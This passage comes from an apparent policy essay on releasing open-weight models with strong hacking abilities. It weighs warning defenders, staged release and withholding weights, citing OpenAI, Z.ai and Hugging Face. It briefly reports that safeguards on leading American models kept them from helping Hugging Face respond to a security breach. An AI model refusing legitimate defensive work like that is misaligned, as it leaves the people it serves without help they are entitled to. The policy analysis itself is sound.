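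If the forecast fails, hosting sites can remove the copies that are easiest to download, and the developer can hold back its next model. But the testers now have a working attack, and publishing it would help anyone who already has the weights. The testers could tell defenders first and publish the details later, as people who find software flaws often do. Until then, other researchers would find the result harder to check.

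### Warning defenders

Once attackers have copies of a model, most of the useful changes are those made outside it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, having reached that conclusion the night before. It released the model on 3 September, which gave defenders nearly four weeks' notice, and it could still restrict access after that. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of a model that it would not be able to restrict after release.

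Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to help defenders by scanning open-source projects' code for flaws, and that the company says its models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 that it rates critical or high. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer. Two weeks' notice may be enough for a software company to fix an urgent flaw, but it does little to help a hospital.

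A warning barely reduces openness if the release then goes ahead. However, attackers can learn from it which model to wait for, and defenders may stop responding after several false alarms.

### Withholding the weights

Withholding the weights is the only option that prevents copies, and developers must choose it before they know whether the forecast is right. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise withholding as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. The decision is difficult partly because tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the machine-learning researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026.

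Developers who withhold a model's weights can still let some people use it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software. If a forecast fails, the companies can respond by cancelling registrations.

Waiting to publish a model's weights can cause permanent losses, even though waiting seems the better choice when the evidence is unclear because only publication is irreversible. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its security breach after the safeguards on leading American models had prevented them from helping. Hugging Face could not have done so if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues list other benefits that depend on open weights, such as adapting models to languages that large companies neglect and spreading control of AI beyond a few firms.

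Withholding a model seems most justified when the harm would be severe and defences will take much longer to put in place than any affordable test can cover, as when the model could help someone make a pathogen. For attacks on well-maintained software, a staged release with early warning may give much of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Withholding also can't undo an earlier release. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, attackers would still have had GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, and could have trained it further.
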